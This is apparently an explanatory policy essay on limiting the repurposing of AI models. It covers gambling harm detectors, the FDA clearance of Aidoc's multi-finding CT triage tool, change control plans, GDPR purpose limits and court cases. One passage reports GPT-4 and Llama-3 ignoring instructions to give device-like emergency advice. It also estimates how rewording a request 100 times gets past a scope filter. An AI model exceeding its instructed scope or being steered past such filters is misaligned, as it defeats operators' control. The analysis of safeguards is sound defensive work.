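The restricted harm detector described earlier reads a monthly table of account figures and returns a number from 0 to 100. A vendor can enforce those limits by wrapping the language model in software that accepts only a customer number, then fetches the figures and adds the fixed instruction. As the model generates its reply, the software can limit it to whole numbers from 0 to 100. Staff can't use this product to write a birthday offer, because they have nowhere to type the request and the model can only return a number.

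Someone could still edit the instruction so that the model rates how likely a customer is to accept a bonus, and the reply would remain a number from 0 to 100. The vendor therefore has to protect the instruction too, for instance by storing it with the program's code and requiring two people to approve any change. This prevents a marketing employee from quickly rewriting the instruction, but it doesn't prevent the vendor from changing it to sell the new function.

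A product that accepts free text needs some way to refuse requests outside its scope. Telling the model to refuse is not enough, as GPT-4 and Llama-3 demonstrated when they gave device-like advice in emergencies despite their instructions. The vendor can add a separate filter that checks each request first. Suppose the filter wrongly passes 2% of out-of-scope requests. Someone who rewords a request 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

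1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

if the attempts are independent. Such a filter would stop most doctors who type a stray question into the wrong box. To stop a persistent user, the vendor would also have to limit attempts or investigate repeated refusals.

A locked model's weights don't change in use. If the vendor also keeps the weights on its own servers, the operator can't retrain the model on a new target. The vendor can lock the settings in the same way. This matters for software that chooses which message to send each customer and penalises predicted harm, because someone could reverse the penalty with a single edit. But a locked model can become outdated. The Quebec gambling detector needed new cut-offs after 30 months, so its users would have been worse off if nobody could adjust it.

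None of this prevents people from using a model's output for a new decision. Narrowing the output may even make that easier, since a marketing team can sort customers more easily by a number from 0 to 100 than by a paragraph of text.

### Eleven findings, eleven tests

A regulator can add a legal limit to the technical ones by approving each use separately. On 7 January 2026, the US regulator cleared a tool from the company Aidoc that examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The tool alerts hospital staff to scans that may show any of eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and an injured spleen. Aidoc (2026) credits the tool to CARE, its foundation model.

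Under the American clearance procedure, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aidoc chose its own earlier tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, as the comparison. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2026), both tools are intended for triage, and Aidoc fine-tuned both from a locked foundation model. The company still had to test every new finding.

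For each of the eleven findings, Aidoc tested the tool on 280 scans from six US sites, and about half the scans showed the condition. Three senior radiologists determined the right answers. Aidoc kept the test scans away from the developers and took them from different periods or hospitals than the training scans. The tool met the target Aidoc had set in advance, an AUC above 0.95, for all eleven. The table gives five of the results, including the highest and lowest AUC and the lowest sensitivity.

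| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 99.3% (96.1–100%) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8%) |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% (93.9–99.6%) | 97.8% (93.8–99.6%) |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 | 95.0% (89.9–98.0%) | 95.7% (91.0–98.4%) |
| Obstructive kidney stone | 0.986 | 94.0% (88.9–97.2%) | 96.9% (92.3–99.2%) |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 95.5% (90.9–98.2%) | 96.0% (91.0–98.7%) |

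This avoids the weakness of the pooled test of 20 uses, in which good results on most uses could hide a bad result on one. Aidoc also needed only 1,769 scans, rather than the 3,080 that eleven separate sets of 280 would have required, because many scans were used in more than one test.

However, a radiologist receives all eleven kinds of alert, so their false alarms add up. The eleven specificities multiply to 76%, so if the errors are independent, about 24% of scans that show none of the conditions would still get at least one flag. The share would be lower if the same difficult scans tended to set off several flags. Most flags could also be wrong, as with the gambling detectors. For example, if one scan in 100 showed appendicitis, only about 31% of appendicitis flags would be correct.

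False alarms do limited harm here because the tool only sends an alert with a low-quality preview marked as unsuitable for diagnosis, and a clinician must then look at the full images. It doesn't remove any scan from the normal queue or move one down. But a hospital could make unflagged scans wait longer without changing the software, and a patient with a condition the tool doesn't look for might then wait the longest. The clearance limits what Aidoc can sell the tool for, but it doesn't prevent a hospital from using the flags for other decisions.

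Aidoc separately submitted four more findings to the FDA, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. The first review took 112 days from receipt to decision, based on the dates in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Aidoc says that its products used to expand "one condition at a time" and that CARE allows it to cover many at once. The model made it practical to put eleven findings in one application, but the FDA still received results for each one. Results can be reported this way because the findings can be listed, which isn't possible for a chatbot that answers any question about a scan.

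*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving the whole model instead, through a process based on aircraft certification. A regulator would authorise the training of any model above a computing threshold, then agree with the developer on release requirements and experiments to test them. A model that passed would receive a card stating the legal conditions for its deployment. The card could forbid a dangerous use before anyone had built a product for it. But the paper lists the difficulty of writing specific, testable and comprehensive requirements as a major challenge, and a regulator concerned with biological weapons might not think to include a rule on betting promotions.

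### Changes agreed in advance

Approving each use can discourage updates, because a manufacturer that must file a new application for every improvement may leave an ageing model in place. Congress addressed this in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows predetermined change control plans.

In the plan, the manufacturer first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then explains how it will make each one, including the data it will use, the tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

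Aidoc's test used scanners from Canon, GE, Philips and Siemens. A hypothetical plan could let the company retrain the tool for a fifth make of scanner if the new version had an AUC above 0.95 for every finding on fresh scans from that make and lost no sensitivity on the other four. If the new version failed for kidney stones, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The clearance letter for the real product mentions no such plan, but it reminds Aidoc that the company must review, approve and document design changes even when they don't require a new application.

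A plan can't include a new intended use because the FDA would have nothing to judge the change against. The pass marks depend on what people will do with the result. A sensitivity of 94% for kidney stones may be good enough for an alert when a radiologist will read every scan, but it would be dangerous if doctors sent patients home without anyone reading the scan. The law also requires a cleared product to have the same intended use as the product it was compared with, so a plan to turn the triage tool into a diagnostic one would undermine the basis of its clearance.

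An intended use can still be broad. The clearance documents treat flagging a torn artery and flagging appendicitis as one intended use with different indications, meaning the conditions the product is for. A limit on intended use alone therefore wouldn't guarantee a separate test for each finding. The documents' conclusion also mistakenly describes both tools as looking for blood clots in the lungs, which are on neither tool's list.

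Change control plans bind manufacturers but not users. Armoundas and Singh recommend distinguishing plans for changes to the product from plans for changes in how people use it. They warn of "human drift", in which users depart from the intended use despite safeguards. For the gambling operator, a usage plan might list which staff can see risk scores and which decisions they can use the scores for, and name the person who must approve additions to either list.

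A manufacturer that rents a model can't describe in advance what the model's developer will change next year. It can commit to keeping the old version until the new one passes a set of tests, and Armoundas and Singh also recommend being able to return to the previous version of high-risk software. Both are possible only if the developer still offers the old version.

### Keeping risk scores away from marketing

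A gambling operator can misuse its detector's scores without changing the detector, so it needs a barrier between the staff who protect customers and the staff who sell to them. In Britain the barrier can't be complete, because operators' marketing systems must exclude customers who show strong indicators of harm.

If the marketing department submits a list of all 10,000 customers and the harm team returns it without the 1,350 flagged customers, the department can compare the two lists and recover every flag. A safer design has a separate service remove the flagged customers and send the messages itself. The service would report only totals and reject very short lists, since the total for a list of one customer would reveal that customer's flag. It could also withhold messages from a random group of unflagged customers, so that a missing message wouldn't prove that a customer was flagged.

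This prevents the marketing department from using the harm detector, but the department could still train its own model on revenue, as DraftKings reportedly did, and reach many of the same people.

The British rule is stronger in that respect because it covers anyone with strong indicators of harm, however the operator selected them for marketing. It also requires operators to stop those customers from taking up new bonus offers. The Gambling Commission expects operators to respond to strong indicators with automated steps. Staff must then review how those steps worked for each customer, and customers must be able to contest automated decisions that affect them.

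The weak point is that each operator defines strong indicators in its own processes, although the Commission's guidance gives examples. An operator can't send offers to customers above its threshold, so it has a financial reason to set the threshold high. A regulator can check the operator's threshold against questionnaire answers from a sample of customers, or set the threshold itself.

An operator could also avoid the problem by not having a good detector. Germany's Interstate Treaty on Gambling rules that out by requiring automated systems that detect addiction early, according to Greo Evidence Insights' *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*. Britain requires operators to monitor customers for a similar purpose, and its Gambling Commission also requires them to evaluate whether their action worked.

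Customers have had little success in enforcing these duties themselves. On 13 November 2026, the High Court dismissed a negligence claim that Luke Ashton's widow had brought against Betfair's operator over his suicide. The court refused to turn the Commission's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). In December 2025, the Court of Appeal had rejected another Betfair customer's case, which relied partly on alleged breaches of the code (3VB, *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute*). The Commission can still penalise an operator or take away its licence.

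The Ashton ruling may also affect operators' incentive to detect harm. Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, quotes the lawyer Bethan Lloyd, who thinks the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a court can hold that an operator knew of a customer's disorder. Lloyd's firm has represented the gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming, so she isn't neutral. If she is right, an operator whose detector flagged a customer might be easier to sue than one that never looked, and only the regulator's requirement to look would offset the advantage of not looking.

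### Purpose limits in data protection law

Data protection law sets a more general limit. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

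A customer's risk score is personal data. An operator that calculated the score to protect the customer would struggle to justify using it to choose whom to tempt with a bonus, because the second purpose works against the first. The principle does allow some reuse. A harm detector reuses betting records that the operator collected to run accounts, but protecting the account holder is much closer to that original purpose.

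The principle is weaker once someone has trained a model, because the model may no longer contain personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who identified this gap, propose attaching the purpose to the model as well. Whoever trains a model would have to state what it is for, and using it for anything else would be unlawful. The insurer in the earlier example couldn't use a medical research model to score applicants, even if the insurer never saw a patient's record. The proposal would cover using a model for a new decision, and it would also cover retraining if the limit passed to any model derived from the original.

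The limit would do less to stop someone from repurposing a general-purpose model with a new instruction. A developer could state that the model's purpose is to assist with language tasks, which would permit both detecting harm and writing promotions. The limit would have to apply to the product built on the model, which can have a narrower stated purpose.

### RTM v Bonne Terre

A narrow purpose may not protect a customer who has agreed to a wider one. In the lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming described earlier, the anonymous customer, known as RTM, alleges among other things that the company breached the purpose limitation principle, but the courts have so far concentrated on whether he consented.

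The company built his profile mainly from his transactions. Its records showed that he had ticked boxes accepting new terms and a privacy notice in 2018, and had then chosen to keep his marketing preferences. The High Court accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found the consent inadequate because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely.

The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It held that consent depends on what a person communicates and on whether the communication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These are objective questions, so consent doesn't depend on what was in the customer's mind or on whether the company knew he was vulnerable.

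The judges had practical reasons. A company can design a clear consent form, but it can't be certain that no customer has a hidden addiction. The same test has to work for other businesses, such as those that sell alcohol. The judges thought that if gambling regulation leaves some vulnerable people unprotected, it is up to the legislature to close that gap.

Under this ruling, a person with a gambling disorder can validly consent to targeted marketing, but the consent must be specific to what the company does with the data. An operator that wanted to choose recipients by their risk of harm would probably have to explain this clearly, and few customers would consent to it.

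Customers still have two other arguments. The court suggested that marketing might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose, and that a breach of the Commission's code could be relevant. The company's lawyer also accepted that if a gambling business has grounds to know that someone is a problem gambler, it can't market to them on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", a legal alternative to consent. A detector's flag could provide those grounds. The High Court had made no finding that the company had them in RTM's case.

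The Court of Appeal did not decide some of RTM's claims, including those about fairness. On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on part of his case. The issues in the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) include whether consent has a subjective element after all.

### Bans on exploitation, and American proposals

Consent matters less under the EU AI Act, which bans some practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

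These bans fill part of the gap left by Article 25, which covers a changed purpose only when the new use is high-risk. They apply to deployers as well as developers, and they cover systems that have a prohibited effect even if nobody intended it, so an operator couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had trained its model on revenue and never used a harm label.

A regulator would still have to prove that the system materially distorted people's behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. For the second ban, it would also have to prove that the system exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities. The list does not name addiction, though a gambling disorder might count as a disability and heavy debt as an economic situation. Greo Evidence Insights gives the example of an AI system that responds to a losing streak with a limited-time offer for placing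 another bet. That could well be exploitative, but the operator would argue that it was ordinary advertising, which the Act's preamble says is not in itself harmful manipulation.

The United States has no equivalent national ban. The SAFE Bet Act, a bill that Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal reintroduced in 2025, would stop sports betting companies from using AI to create promotions for individual customers. It would also restrict using AI to track how individuals gamble. Lawmakers would have to word that restriction carefully, because a harm detector tracks the same behaviour.

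Tupikova (2026), in *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*, reports that Maine's draft code for online casinos wouldn't add a rule on AI. Ohio's proposal to restrict the advertising sent to customers who have turned on responsible gambling tools may be easier to enforce than a ban on AI. An inspector can check whether a customer received an advertisement after turning on a tool, without having to decide whether the software that sent it counts as AI.

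### Useful reuse and weak enforcement

Strict purpose limits could also block valuable work. Aidoc used one foundation model to detect aortic dissection and then eleven other findings. If the law had tied that model to its first use, the company would have had to start again, and hospitals might have waited longer for the other alerts. Researchers may also find a good use that nobody could have foreseen when developers trained the model.

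Shen and colleagues describe a related problem with data. A dataset for self-driving cars in one city might suit similar cities, but engineers lack good measures of how similar two applications must be to share a dataset. Without such measures, a law has to either allow untested reuse or forbid reuse that would have been safe.

The Aidoc clearance suggests a compromise in which a company could reuse a model freely in development but would need new evidence before relying on it for a new purpose. The law could ban outright only reuse that works against the people the model was meant to protect, such as targeting gamblers with promotions because they have high harm scores. That ban would hinder few legitimate projects.

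Enforcement is the harder problem. Swansea University researchers found that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaching the GDPR (*Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds*, Swansea University, 2026). Of the 624 sites they audited, 24% offered no way to switch off tracking (*86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law*, The News International, 2026). These breaches concern cookie banners, so they aren't evidence that operators misuse risk scores. But anyone can inspect a cookie banner by visiting the website, while only people inside the company can see a risk score copied into a marketing database.
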